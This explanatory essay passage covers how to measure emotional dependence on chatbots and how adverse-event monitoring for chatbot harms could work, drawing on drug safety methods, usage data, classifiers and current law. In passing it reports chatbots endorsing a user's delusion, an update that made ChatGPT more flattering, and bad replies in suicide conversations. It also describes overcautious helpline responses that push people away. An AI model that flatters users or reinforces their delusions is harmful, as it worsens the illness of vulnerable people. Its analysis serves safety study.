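| LLM-D12, relationship part | "It helps me feel less alone when I need to talk to someone" | Leon, or anyone a chatbot has comforted |
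| HAABI | "I am deeply emotionally dependent on interacting with the AI" | Someone who is fond of it and has never tried to stop |

The LLM-D12 statement describes a benefit. Other statements in the same part are about sharing private details and treating the chatbot as a genuine companion, so Leon could score highly without finding it hard to stop or being harmed by continuing. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* warns that scales modelled on addiction may also confuse emotional dependence with practical dependence. On one measure it covers, 76 per cent of 1,000 users scored light to moderate, a share so large that the scores probably reflect a good deal of ordinary usefulness.

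*When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable* describes the AI Attachment Scale, by Kasturiratna and Hartanto. Its 15 statements separately measure emotional closeness to AI, using AI in place of human contact, and treating AI with respect or moral concern. Only the statements about replacing human contact cover a likely harm.

Researchers typically check a new scale in several steps, as in *Measuring Love Toward AI* (2026), which developed a scale of romantic love for AI. The researchers wrote statements based on earlier work and expert opinion. They then used factor analysis to find groups of statements that people tended to answer alike, and tested whether the same groups appeared in new data. They also checked whether scores correlated with those on related scales, were distinct from measures of other things, and differed between groups of people who were expected to differ. Finally,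 they compared scores with outcomes that their theory predicted.

A scale can pass most of these checks and still measure something other than what its name says. In the Spanish LLM-D12, the statement about feeling less alone had a scalability coefficient of 0.64. This coefficient shows how well a statement helps rank people along a single scale, and researchers usually call anything above 0.5 strong. So the statement belongs with the others about relationships, but the coefficient doesn't show that it is a sign of dependence. The obvious way to check for dependence is to see whether high scorers struggle when they try to use the chatbot less.

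Strongly worded questions can miss people who are dependent. In the study of young adults, those classed as dependent typically scored 2.5 out of 5 on always needing chatbots to be available, compared with 1 for the rest. But both groups typically gave the lowest possible answer when asked whether losing access would be unbearable. That question might identify Owen, but it would probably miss Ruth.

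Questionnaires intrude least on privacy, since people can answer anonymously and skip questions. But they depend on people noticing and admitting what they do. *Attachment Styles and AI Chatbot Interactions* (2026) states that 92.9 per cent of users showed companionship-like behaviour in their chat logs, but only 11.8 per cent reported it. Some who didn't report it may have been hiding it, but others probably came for entertainment and never thought of the chatbot as company.

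### What usage records can show

Usage records avoid the problem of memory, but they need careful reading. These invented figures cover four weeks for the same four people:

| Record | Priya | Leon | Ruth | Owen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hours a week | 30 | 7 | 3.5 | 35 |
| Nights with use after 1 a.m. | 0 | 0 | 2 | 19 |
| Times they deleted and reinstalled the app | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Calls to friends and family, compared with last year | Same | Same | Down by half | Down by half |

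Ranking them by hours would put Priya next to Owen and Ruth last. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* points out that equally frequent use can be casual enjoyment for one person and the main way of managing emotions for another. Knowing when use rises would reveal more. If Ruth chats longer after every difficult phone call, she is probably using the chatbot to calm herself.

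Night use is worth tracking because Morrin lists disrupted sleep among the harms that can occur even when a chatbot writes nothing unsafe. But someone may be awake late because they work nights, have a new baby, or had insomnia before they started using the chatbot. A change from their earlier pattern is therefore better evidence than late use alone.

Failed attempts to cut down come closest to the definition of dependence. A company could count how often someone deletes and reinstalls its app, cancels and renews a subscription, or sets a time limit and overrides it. But these records wouldn't show why someone came back, and someone who moved to a competitor would look as if they had succeeded in cutting down. In a study described in PsyPost's *People with attachment anxiety are more vulnerable to problematic AI use*, Shupeng Heng and Ziwan Zhang used a scale to ask people directly about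 failed attempts. Combining the answers with the records would be better than using either alone.

A chatbot company usually can't see whether time with its product has replaced time with other people. Ruth's half-hour with the chatbot might have replaced television rather than time with her sister. To find out, researchers need diaries or phone records, but phone records also contain information about her sister, who never agreed to take part. Even without the messages themselves, timestamps can reveal when someone sleeps, works or prays.

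### Reading the conversations

Companies can also run classifiers, programs that sort text into categories, on the conversations themselves. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being* (Phang, Chan and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI and MIT researchers searched over 3 million ChatGPT conversations for emotional cues and surveyed more than 4,000 users. They linked the survey to the conversations so they could compare what people wrote with how they described their own use.

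The best-known estimate comes from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025). It found that around 0.15 per cent of weekly users and 0.03 per cent of messages showed potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. ChatGPT had over 800 million weekly users, so this was about 1.2 million people. OpenAI's guidelines describe concerning use as exclusive attachment at the expense of relationships, wellbeing or obligations. That is close to emotional dependence, but a classifier can detect such harm only if the user mentions it.

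OpenAI reported a drop in undesired replies at the same time, but this measures ChatGPT's behavior, not users' dependence. Users could be just as dependent on a chatbot that encourages them to see their friends.

The 0.15 per cent figure appears to be OpenAI's latest published rate for reliance. OpenAI's *Update on mental health-related work* describes new tests that simulate long conversations. OpenAI says its work on recognising risks that build up over time focuses on self-harm and harm to others.

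Anthropic's first figures measured emotional use in general, not dependence. *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) found that 2.9 per cent of conversations were emotional or personal, and that companionship and role play together made up less than 0.5 per cent. Anthropic did not follow individual users and acknowledged that this made dependence difficult to study. The University of Michigan's *People are asking AI models for life advice* describes a more recent analysis of a million conversations. About 6 per cent sought personal advice, but asking for advice, such as whether to take a job, is not a sign of dependence either.

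Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, came closer to measuring emotional dependence. They analysed 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. A small model removed irrelevant conversations, and a larger one, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the rest for attachment and reliance. Mild reliance includes discomfort without the AI, moderate reliance means difficulty functioning without it, and severe reliance means being unable to function. Severe attachment and severe reliance each appeared in more than one conversation in 10,000. Both were rarer than severe vulnerability, which appeared in about one in 300.

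Over 95 per cent of the model's ratings fell within one level of a human's. That is a lenient test on a four-level scale, because a program that always output "mild" would be within one level of everything except "severe". The first filter also removed slightly more than a tenth of the conversations it should have let through.

A more basic limit is that each rating covers a single conversation. One of the sample phrases for severe reliance is "I can't get through my day without you", which Priya might type as a joke after the chatbot fixed her spreadsheet. Ruth might never write anything like it, even if she relied on the chatbot heavily. The Claude figures also can't be compared directly with OpenAI's, because they are shares of conversations and OpenAI's are shares of users. Someone who starts 50 chats a week counts up to 50 times in a share of conversations but only once in a share of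 users.

Classifiers intrude most on privacy because they process people's most intimate messages. Sharma and colleagues used a tool that gives researchers grouped summaries instead of the original conversations. These summaries are enough to estimate how common dependence is, but identifying dependent individuals would require a company to keep a label on their accounts, which could leak or come up in a divorce case. The company might also be tempted to use the label to target marketing at people who can't stop using its product.

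### Why most warnings would be wrong

Suppose 0.15 per cent of users really are emotionally dependent, and a detector has 90 per cent sensitivity and 99 per cent specificity. It catches 90 of every 100 dependent users and correctly clears 99 of every 100 others. Among a million users:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependent | 1,350 | 150 | 1,500 |
| Not dependent | 9,985 | 988,515 | 998,500 |
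| Total | 11,335 | 988,665 | 1,000,000 |

share of warnings that are right = 1,350 ÷ 11,335 ≈ 12%

Most of these warnings are wrong because few users are dependent. The OCD detector described earlier had the same problem, but dependence is much rarer, so 88 per cent of the people flagged aren't dependent. Across 1.2 billion users, the detector would wrongly flag about 12 million people. OpenAI acknowledges the problem in a footnote and compares it to screening for a rare disease.

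The errors also distort the overall rate. This detector flags 1.1 per cent of users, over seven times the true share. If researchers know its error rates, they can correct for them:

true rate = (flagged rate − false-positive rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

If OpenAI's 0.15 per cent is an uncorrected count, it includes any users flagged by mistake, so those users can make up no more than about 0.15 per cent of the total. With a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent and the same sensitivity, the true figure would be about 0.06 per cent. With a false-positive rate of 0.15 per cent, every flag could be a mistake. But if the detector misses many dependent people, the true figure could be higher than OpenAI's.

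If one suspicious message is enough to flag a user, heavy users are more likely to be flagged by mistake. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags one harmless message in 10,000 and its errors are independent. Someone who sends 100 harmless messages in a week has about a 1 per cent chance of being wrongly flagged that week, and someone who sends 1,000 has nearly a 10 per cent chance. A company could then mistake the higher rate of flags among heavy users for evidence that they are more dependent.

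A detector like this can still track trends. If the number of dependent people doubled, the flagged total would rise from 11,335 to 12,670, far more than chance would explain in a sample of a million. But the detector's accuracy has to stay the same. If its specificity fell from 99 to 98.8 per cent, the total would rise to about 13,300 even if the number of dependent people hadn't changed. New slang or a different mix of users could cause such a drop, so researchers would have to keep checking the detector against human judgement. OpenAI warns that its future measurements may not be comparable with its earlier ones.

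Intervening with individuals requires more evidence. Suppose everyone flagged answered a short questionnaire with 80 per cent sensitivity and 95 per cent specificity, and its errors were independent of the detector's. The questionnaire would pick out 1,080 dependent people and 499 others, so about 68 per cent of the remaining warnings would be right. That might justify offering someone help. A reminder to take a break needs less certainty because it does little harm to a wrongly flagged person, while telling a relative or locking an account would need much more.

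### Is it attachment or addiction at all?

Onour Impram, Attila Szabo and their colleagues argue that researchers have been too quick to use the words "attachment" and "addiction". Their 2026 review in Addictive Behaviors Reports, which Dolan describes, checked 12 studies of robots and chatbots against strict psychological definitions of both terms. People had formed bonds that mattered to them, but the studies did not show true attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction. The reviewers also reject the idea that warm feelings lead to a disorder by a single path.

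The review shows that the evidence is weak, but it doesn't rule out that some people have a disorder. It covers work up to 2025 and may not include every relevant study. The records of the original search were lost, so the team had to verify each source later. Two of the 12 studies were preprints.

Julian De Freitas disagrees about attachment. According to Harvard D3, he applies the same four markers to AI companions and argues that these companions draw on the psychological systems people use to give and receive care. The secure base is probably the hardest marker to demonstrate. Leon would meet it only if having the chatbot to come back to led him to try more things in the outside world, and a survey of how close he feels to the chatbot can't show that.

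The study in UBC's *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* examined 334 Reddit posts in which users described being addicted, comparing them with six components of behavioural addiction: preoccupation, changes in mood, needing more, withdrawal, conflict with the rest of life, and relapse. Treuer and Incze (2026), in *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk*, argue that an addiction framework is also useful because compulsive use could interact with a person's vulnerability to psychosis, but they don't test this proposal. Posts from people who say they are addicted also can't be used to estimate how common addiction is.

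The six components can also make a harmless passion look like an illness. A keen marathon runner thinks about running all day, feels better afterwards, needs longer runs and is miserable when injured. Daniel Kardefelt-Winther and colleagues (2017) argued for strict criteria so that researchers wouldn't mistake common habits for disorders. The runner would meet these criteria only if running caused serious, lasting harm and she could not stop.

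Withdrawal is particularly hard to interpret. *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots* likens users' distress after Replika removed erotic role play to withdrawal, while noting that it may not be clinically diagnosable. Grief would look much the same. A woman whose friend moves abroad may cry and sleep badly for weeks without having been addicted to her friend.

Impram and Szabo are probably right that the studies don't establish a new disorder. But whatever psychologists call his problem, Owen needs help, and researchers can measure lost sleep, failed courses and missed phone calls.

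### A randomised pause

The most direct way to test whether someone can do without a chatbot is to take it away for a while. Participants should be assigned at random to stop, because people who choose to stop are probably the ones who find it easy. The two-week ChatGPT pause described earlier worked this way, but its participants mostly used ChatGPT for work and information. A trial of emotional dependence would need people who rely on a chatbot for comfort, including some who have already tried to cut down.

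A pause alone would not distinguish Ruth from Priya, who would also be upset to lose a tool she needs for work. So the trial should have three groups. One would carry on as before, another would stop for two weeks, and the third would switch to an equally capable assistant with no memory of them and no companion personality. Priya should do well with the replacement. If Ruth struggles with it as much as she would with no chatbot at all, she is relying on her particular companion.

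Before the pause, participants would predict how badly they would cope. Each evening during the pause, they would briefly report their mood, sleep, urge to chat and contact with other people. Leon might miss his companion for a few days and then go out more. Distress that lasted, or that stopped someone from working or sleeping, would be much stronger evidence of dependence. Because participants would know the chatbot was coming back, the trial would cause less grief than a permanent shutdown such as Soulmate's.

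Stopping chatbot use suddenly carries risks. Morrin points out that endings imposed on patients in psychotherapy are associated with poorer outcomes, although this doesn't prove that a pause from a chatbot would do harm. Researchers could reduce use gradually, offer human support and exclude anyone at risk of suicide, but that exclusion would leave out some of the people most likely to be dependent.

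Pausing access to the app intrudes less on privacy than reading conversations, because researchers need only the evening reports and a record of whether the person used the app. Participants should be able to unlock the app at any time without losing their payment. Someone who unlocks it at two in the morning on the third night should stay in the analysis, because the trial is meant to identify such people.

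## What would adverse-event monitoring for chatbots look like?

Adverse-event monitoring for chatbots could work much like drug safety monitoring. Users, relatives and doctors would report serious harms, an independent body would look for patterns in the reports, and researchers would check those patterns against health records. Each report would need to identify the version of the model, because companies change chatbots far more often than drugs. No country appears to have such a system for general-purpose chatbots. Most reporting laws cover either medical devices or catastrophes, but the European Union's rules for the most powerful models also cover serious harm to mental health.

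### How drug safety monitoring works

Drug trials are usually too small to find rare harms, so regulators keep watching for them after a drug goes on sale. Britain began collecting doctors' reports of suspected side effects in 1964, after the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies.

Monitoring starts with definitions. Drug regulators call an adverse event serious if, for example, it kills the patient, threatens their life, puts them in hospital or leaves them disabled. Mental health needs an equally precise definition, because the reported rate of side effects in therapy depends heavily on what researchers ask.

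Doctors and patients then send in reports, without having to prove that the drug was responsible. The regulator's staff search the reports for signals, combinations of a drug and an event that appear more often than expected. Reviewers assess whether the drug probably caused the event in individual cases. Because many people never send a report, regulators also follow patients actively. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), for instance, can search insurance and medical records covering millions of people. If the evidence is strong enough, a regulator can change the drug's label, restrict who takes it or remove it from sale.

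Voluntary reports work best for harms that are otherwise very rare. Thalidomide's limb defects were so unusual that a few cases close together alarmed doctors. Heart attacks are common, so doctors had little reason to blame one on rofecoxib, a painkiller that Merck withdrew in 2004 after a randomised trial showed that it increased the risk. Chatbots may well cause harms of both kinds. People will notice a man who believes that a goddess is trapped inside his phone, but they are unlikely to report that a woman sees her friends slightly less each month.

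Testing before release can't replace adverse-event monitoring. In *Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support*, Steenstra, Pedrelli and colleagues (2026) simulated 369 therapy sessions to find dangerous replies, but they note that someone only playing a patient can't suffer a real adverse event. They also found no study showing that assessments with simulated patients can predict which therapy will make real people worse.

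### Comparing two versions of a model

The simplest way to look for a signal is the proportional reporting ratio. It compares the share of one product's reports that describe a particular event with the share for other products. These invented figures are for two versions of the same chatbot:

| | Reports of delusions | Other reports | All reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| New version | 30 | 170 | 200 |
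| Old version | 40 | 760 | 800 |

ratio = (30 ÷ 200) ÷ (40 ÷ 800) = 0.15 ÷ 0.05 = 3

Delusions make up three times as large a share of the new version's reports. Stephen Evans, Patrick Waller and Suzie Davis (2001) suggested investigating when there are at least three reports, this ratio is at least 2, and the chi-squared statistic, which tests whether chance could explain the difference, is at least 4. Here chi-squared is about 25, so the new version easily qualifies for investigation.

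The ratio can be calculated without the number of users, which companies rarely publish for each version. But it can change for reasons unrelated to delusions. If the new version fixed a fault that deleted people's chats, and 100 of its other reports disappeared as a result, delusions would make up 30 of the remaining 100 reports. The ratio would double to 6, although no more people were deluded than before. And if both versions caused delusions equally often, the ratio would be close to 1 and would not show the harm.

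If the company disclosed that 10 million people had used the new version and 40 million the old one, the rates would be 3 reports of delusions per million users for the new version and 1 per million for the old. A rate per user is easier to interpret than a share of reports, though it still depends on who reports.

### When reports point the wrong way

In 2009 the FDA put its strongest warning on varenicline, a drug that helps people stop smoking, after reports of depression, hostility and suicidal behaviour among people who took it. But smokers have more mental illness than other people, and quitting can itself make people miserable. Robert Anthenelli and colleagues (2016) randomly assigned more than 8,000 smokers to varenicline, another drug, nicotine patches or a placebo. Varenicline did not significantly increase serious psychiatric problems, and the FDA removed the warning later that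 year.

Reports about chatbots could easily mislead in the same way, because they could be accurate in every detail and still be wrong about the cause. Someone who talks to a chatbot until dawn may already be manic, and someone who asks it about suicide was probably in distress before typing the question.

Most drug side effects also go unreported, typically about 94 per cent according to Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir's (2006) review of 37 studies. The share that goes unreported can change quickly. A week of news stories about "AI psychosis" would lead more relatives to recognise what is happening to someone they love, and others to blame a chatbot for an illness it had nothing to do with. Reports would rise even if the chatbot had not changed.

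### Judging a single case

Reviewers of drug reports ask a fairly standard set of questions about each case. One widely used version, published by Cláudio Naranjo and colleagues in 1981, has ten questions, most of which also make sense for a chatbot. Suppose Idris, who is 26, goes into hospital believing that a chatbot has chosen him to prevent a war, and his sister reports it.

| Question | What the records show |
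|---|---|
| Which came first? | Idris mentioned the mission on 2 February, and the chatbot endorsed it that night |
| Did more use go with more illness? | He went from one hour a day to five as he became surer |
| Did he improve after stopping? | Yes, over three weeks, while taking antipsychotic medication |
| Did the belief return when he started again? | He hasn't started again |
| What else could explain it? | He lost his job in January and had slept badly since Christmas |

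A reviewer would probably call the chatbot's contribution possible. The idea was his own, his growing use could have been a symptom, and the medication could account for his recovery. Giving him the chatbot back to see whether he relapsed would be unethical.

Chatbot monitoring has an advantage over drug monitoring because a transcript records each exchange, while a doctor can't observe what a pill did at each hour of the night. Idris's transcript might show that the chatbot brought up the war first, or that it told him 12 times to get some sleep. But there is no record of what he would have believed in March if he had never opened the app.

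### Cases that would have happened anyway

So many people use chatbots that some will develop psychosis soon after a chat even if chatbots are harmless. Hannah Jongsma and colleagues (2019) combined studies from 2002 to 2017 and estimated 26.6 new cases of psychotic disorder per 100,000 people a year. ChatGPT did not exist then, so this rate can't include cases it caused. For ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users:

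expected cases = 1,200,000,000 × 26.6 ÷ 100,000 ≈ 319,000 a year

Coincidental cases would occur at a rate of about 36 an hour, so the 102 reports of delusions that the Human Line Project collected in six months equal less than three hours of them. Reports that someone used ChatGPT and then became psychotic are therefore very weak evidence that the chatbot was the cause, however many people they describe. The small number of reports doesn't show that chatbots are safe either, since most people who were harmed have never heard of the project.

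The estimate is rough. In an earlier study of 17 areas in Europe and Brazil, Jongsma and colleagues found that rates varied eightfold, and ChatGPT's users live almost everywhere. They may also be younger than the people in those studies, and psychosis often begins in early adulthood.

Observed-against-expected analysis uses this kind of baseline to test for harm. Researchers calculate how many cases a group should have by coincidence over a set period, then count how many it actually has. Vaccine regulators rely on it because they, too, have to interpret illnesses among enormous numbers of mostly healthy people. Suppose a health service can follow 10 million chatbot users for 30 days after an update:

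expected cases = 10,000,000 × (30 ÷ 365) × 26.6 ÷ 100,000 ≈ 219

With chance variation alone, the count would usually fall between about 190 and 248. If the records contained 300 cases, the ratio of observed to expected cases would be 1.37, and someone should urgently find out why.

An update that caused psychosis in one user in 100,000 would add 100 cases, which this analysis would detect. If the rate were one in a million, the update would add only ten cases, too few to distinguish from ordinary variation, though an update to ChatGPT would still harm 1,200 people at that rate.

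The observed count has to come from health records. If people reported only 6 per cent of cases, the 219 coincidental cases would produce about 13 reports. An update that doubled the true number of cases would produce about 26 reports, and comparing those with the expected 219 cases would make the chatbot look protective.

### Model updates as natural tests

Chatbot users may have a higher risk of psychosis than the general population for reasons unrelated to chatbots, so the best comparison is with similar users of a different version of the chatbot. Companies create such comparisons whenever they change a model. If delusions increase among a chatbot's users after an update makes it more flattering, but not among users of a rival product, the update may well be the cause.

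There is a hint of this in the reports to the Human Line Project. Most of the 86 harms that Morrin and colleagues could date began in the six months from April 2025, when an update made ChatGPT more flattering and it also gained memory across chats.

Rising use is the obvious rival explanation. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) cites figures showing that ChatGPT grew from 300 million weekly users in January 2025 to about 850 million in December. But if growth were the only cause, onsets should have kept increasing through the autumn. They might have done so without appearing in the data, because the form closed in early February 2026 and families can take months to realise what is wrong. OpenAI also replaced GPT-4o as the default model in August, which could have caused a real fall.

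The reports give only the month and year in which harm began, which is too coarse to separate these explanations, because OpenAI began withdrawing the April update within about four days. A few days of unusual flattery also can't easily explain six months of onsets, unless it started beliefs that people noticed much later. Memory across chats and GPT-4o's ordinary agreeableness both lasted longer and seem more plausible causes.

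A company could run a much better test by releasing each update to a randomly chosen tenth of its users two weeks before everyone else. Both groups would experience the same news and the same season, so the update would be the most likely cause of any difference in crisis messages or hospital admissions. Companies already compare versions this way, but to find out which one people like, as OpenAI did before the April release.

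Researchers could also learn from what happens when a model is withdrawn. OpenAI retired GPT-4o in February 2026. If the model had been sustaining people's delusions, psychiatric admissions should then have fallen among its last users compared with similar users of other models. Admissions might have risen first, because some of those users were grieving. Researchers would need OpenAI's records and the users' permission to check.

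### What monitoring exists

Britain has the most relevant system, but it applies only to medical devices. The MHRA, the regulator that runs the Yellow Card scheme, published its *Report on Adverse Event (AE) reporting in digital mental health technologies (DMHTs)* in 2025. Since June 2025, stricter rules have required device makers to monitor their products after sale and report serious incidents. The MHRA's examples include therapy chatbots that enable suicidal thoughts or delusions. An app normally counts as a device if its maker says it treats depression, but a general-purpose chatbot that offers the same comfort normally does not.

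Even researchers who test digital treatments often fail to report harm. The MHRA cites a review that found only 26 per cent of trials reported adverse events in their main results paper.

The Human Line Project accepts reports about any chatbot and has done more than most companies to make these harms visible. But it designed its form for support rather than research. Relatives could say which product the person had used and whether there had been a hospital admission, an arrest or a divorce, but the project did not ask for the model version or a transcript. Morrin and colleagues discarded 52 of the 237 responses because they were duplicates, too vague or otherwise unusable.

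News-based databases are worse for counting. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. A program found two matching entries for 2024, describing two victims. For 2025 it found 12 entries, which it counted as between 10,014 and 110,025 harms. Almost all of the increase came from two entries, one about OpenAI's estimate of how many users showed signs of suicidal thoughts. A similar database run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, had 77 matches for 2025. After the researchers removed duplicates and general news stories, three individual cases were left.

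They therefore propose estimating harm and exposure separately. They estimate that Americans had about 4 million conversations with chatbots about suicidal thoughts or self-harm in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. The estimated number of conversations with a bad reply rose from about 2.4 million to 4 million, but their share fell from 60 to 33 per cent. They call this pattern "mitigating", meaning that each conversation is safer even though the total number of bad ones has grown. After allowing for uncertainty, they put the probability that this label is correct at only 59 per cent.

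I would trust the direction more than the totals.

The researchers applied OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT to every chatbot. OpenAI had measured bad replies in deliberately challenging conversations, where they are more common, so the total of 4 million is probably too high. The same bias affects both years, so it matters less for the trend. The figures count bad replies, and nobody knows how many of those replies hurt someone.

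OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.07 per cent of weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, which would have been about 560,000 people. Berta Moreno-Küstner and colleagues (2018) found that around four people in 1,000 have a psychotic disorder in any given year, so OpenAI's figure is not evidence that ChatGPT makes people ill. The figure would be more useful if OpenAI published it every month for each model. Mengesha and colleagues note that, as of May 2026, Google had released no comparable figures on suicidal conversations with Gemini.

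### What the law covers

Several laws already make AI companies report something, but few of them cover the harms in question.

| Rules | What companies must report | Psychological harm |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 | Number of crisis referrals, and safety protocols | Suicidal thoughts only |
| California SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | Not in practice |
| New York RAISE Act | Catastrophic harms, security breaches, loss of control | Not in practice |
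| EU AI Act and code of practice | Serious incidents | Yes, if serious |
| UK and US device rules | Serious incidents involving medical devices | Yes, but only for devices |

California's SB 243 comes closest to adverse-event monitoring for chatbots (California Legislature, *Companion chatbots*, 2025). From July 2027, companies that run companion chatbots must tell the state's Office of Suicide Prevention each year how many times they referred users to a crisis service. They must also describe how they detect and respond to suicidal thoughts. They don't have to report delusions, dependence or what happened to users afterwards.

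The number of referrals is hard to interpret. It could double because more users are suicidal, because the company's software gets better at detecting them, or because the company becomes more cautious and sends helpline numbers to people who have only mentioned a sad film.

*California Senate Bill 53* (2025) has better reporting rules but a much narrower purpose. It requires developers of the most powerful models to report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Members of the public can report too. But the law mainly concerns stolen models, loss of control and catastrophes that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people in a single incident. Psychological harm happens to one user at a time, so a flaw that contributed to 1,000 separate suicides probably wouldn't qualify.

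New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in 2027, is similarly limited to catastrophic harms, security breaches and loss of control, according to Mengesha and colleagues.

The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems and of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents, including serious harm to a person's health. The accompanying code of practice, which model companies can follow to show that they comply, specifies that this harm may be mental or physical. It allows up to 15 days for a first report, or 10 if someone has died. A psychotic episode that a chatbot had made worse could therefore count as a serious incident, but a lost friendship or a habit of chatting late into the night probably wouldn't.

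This duty still depends on a company learning about the harm and accepting that its model may have led to it. Mengesha and colleagues add that reports go to different parts of the EU system, that nobody has to combine or publish them, and that neither the Act nor the code specifies how to analyse the data companies collect.

The US FDA has not settled its position on general-purpose chatbots. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. An analysis by the law firm Covington, *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), notes that the paper leaves open which functions count as devices. In the paper, the FDA asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale in return for stronger monitoring afterwards. That would be risky for chatbots unless the monitoring were already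 working.

FDA's page *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* states that the agency's paper is not guidance and proposes no change in policy. *GenAI*, from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, reports that FDA received more than 500 comments, with widely differing advice. Covington expects that formal policy could take months or years.

### A design that suits chatbots

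A monitoring system should start with a short list of serious events: suicide and attempted suicide, self-harm, violence, psychiatric admission, and new or clearly worse delusions or mania. It could separately record slower harms, such as a lost job or repeated failed attempts to stop using a chatbot. An upsetting conversation alone shouldn't count, because honest support is sometimes upsetting.

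Reports need to come from users, their relatives and friends, and doctors. In the 185 reports that Morrin and colleagues analysed, relatives and friends mentioned isolation 54 percentage points more often than users did, and loss of insight 38 points more often. The gap in loss of insight is expected, since people who have lost insight don't know it. A button inside the app would miss many of these cases. Relatives need a form that doesn't require an account, and doctors need one that takes two minutes.

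Idris's sister couldn't be expected to know which version of the model he had used. The company should supply the version, the chatbot's hidden instructions, and whether memory was on. It would have to keep those records for at least a year or two, since families often report late. Once someone files a report, it should also preserve the chats so that Idris can decide after he recovers whether to donate them.

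Companies would also provide figures on how many people used each version each week, for how long, and in which age groups. Without these figures, nobody can tell whether reports rose because the chatbot became more harmful or because more people used it.

Morrin proposes that clinicians lead the monitoring by sending brief reports of suspected cases, inviting patients to donate transcripts and linking both to health records. The records would show later admissions, changes in medication and self-harm. Morrin also suggests inviting some of these patients to join supervised experiments that compare chatbot settings, such as levels of sycophancy.

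Linked records would have to cover many people. In a panel of one million users, researchers would expect about 266 new cases of psychosis a year even if chatbots caused none, which is enough to detect a large increase. But if 1 per cent of the panel were very heavy users, researchers would expect fewer than three cases among those 10,000 people. To monitor that group, they would need a larger panel or a more common outcome, such as emergency mental health visits.

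An independent body should run the system, because a company has an incentive to interpret borderline cases in its own favour. JCOTS suggests that companies in Virginia could report adverse incidents to the state's health departments, but it also warns that no state agency has the technical expertise to oversee such a law. A national medicines regulator would have more experience with safety signals, but it would have to hire people who understand how a model changes between versions.

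Finally, the body needs to decide in advance what it will do with a signal. The thresholds might look like this:

| Evidence | Response |
|---|---|
| Three or more serious reports and a reporting ratio of at least 2 | Reviewers read the transcripts within two weeks |
| The same fault in several transcripts, or more crises in a randomised release | The company pauses the update and tests a correction |
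| Health records or a controlled comparison show serious harm | The body can order a change or a withdrawal |

A chatbot that gives out suicide instructions needs correcting the same day, without waiting for statistics. Acting early is easier with chatbots than with drugs, because a company can often restore an older model in about a day. But a sudden change can distress people attached to the current model, so the monitoring body should prefer a targeted correction when one would work.

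### Privacy

Chat transcripts can reveal an affair, a diagnosis or a crime, often somebody else's. SB 243 protects users by banning personal information from companies' reports, but this also prevents anyone from following up a case. Morrin's proposal would instead require consent, store names separately from the data and let researchers use the data only in secure systems.

Those protections reduce the risk but don't remove it. A court might demand a donated transcript, for example in a custody dispute, so donors would need legal protection as well as encryption. People should also be able to report an event without sharing any of their chats, because such a report, though less informative, is much better than none.

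### False alarms

A system that checks many combinations of events and versions will raise false alarms even if nothing is wrong. If it tested for 20 kinds of event in ten versions each week, and each test had a 2.5 per cent chance of a false alarm, it would raise about five a week. It would be practical to read some transcripts after each alarm, but unreasonable to withdraw a model each time.

Overreaction can also harm users. A company that feared reports might make its chatbot answer every mention of sadness with a helpline number, and some people would then stop confiding in it or anyone else. The body should therefore also record apparent benefits, such as a user who credits a chatbot with stopping a suicide attempt. These accounts would be as hard to verify as the reports of harm, but leaving them out would bias the body's decisions towards restriction.

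### Liability

Companies may reasonably worry that every report will become evidence in a lawsuit, and this could lead them to avoid looking for harm. Drug law addresses part of the problem by stating that a report isn't an admission that the drug caused the event. Aviation offers stronger protection. Since 1976, NASA has collected confidential safety reports from American pilots, and the aviation regulator generally doesn't penalise pilots for honest mistakes they report promptly.

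That protection shouldn't keep the results secret. SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law but requires the state to publish anonymised totals. Publishing chatbot totals by product and version would let outsiders spot a dangerous model without identifying any user. People who were harmed should also keep their right to sue, because reporting an incident to a safety body doesn't compensate them for costs such as a hospital stay.

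### Is this treating ordinary talk as medicine?

People don't file reports when a friend gives bad advice, and most chatbot conversations are about everyday tasks such as recipes, spreadsheets and homework. Requiring a licence to offer any emotional support would be intrusive and would probably deprive people of help they value.

A duty to report serious harm is much less demanding than a licensing requirement, and it isn't unique to medicine. American cosmetics companies must report serious adverse events to the FDA within 15 business days, and this duty doesn't make their products drugs. Chatbots also differ from a friend who gives bad advice because they reach hundreds of millions of people.

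In the United States, free speech is a harder problem. JCOTS notes an ongoing debate about whether the First Amendment protects what chatbots write and users' right to read it. A reporting duty doesn't restrict what a chatbot may say, so it should be easier to defend than a rule that does, but a court could still block it. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that made social media companies report how they moderated certain kinds of content. A duty to report hospital admissions and deaths would be more likely to survive than a duty to report opinions about speech.
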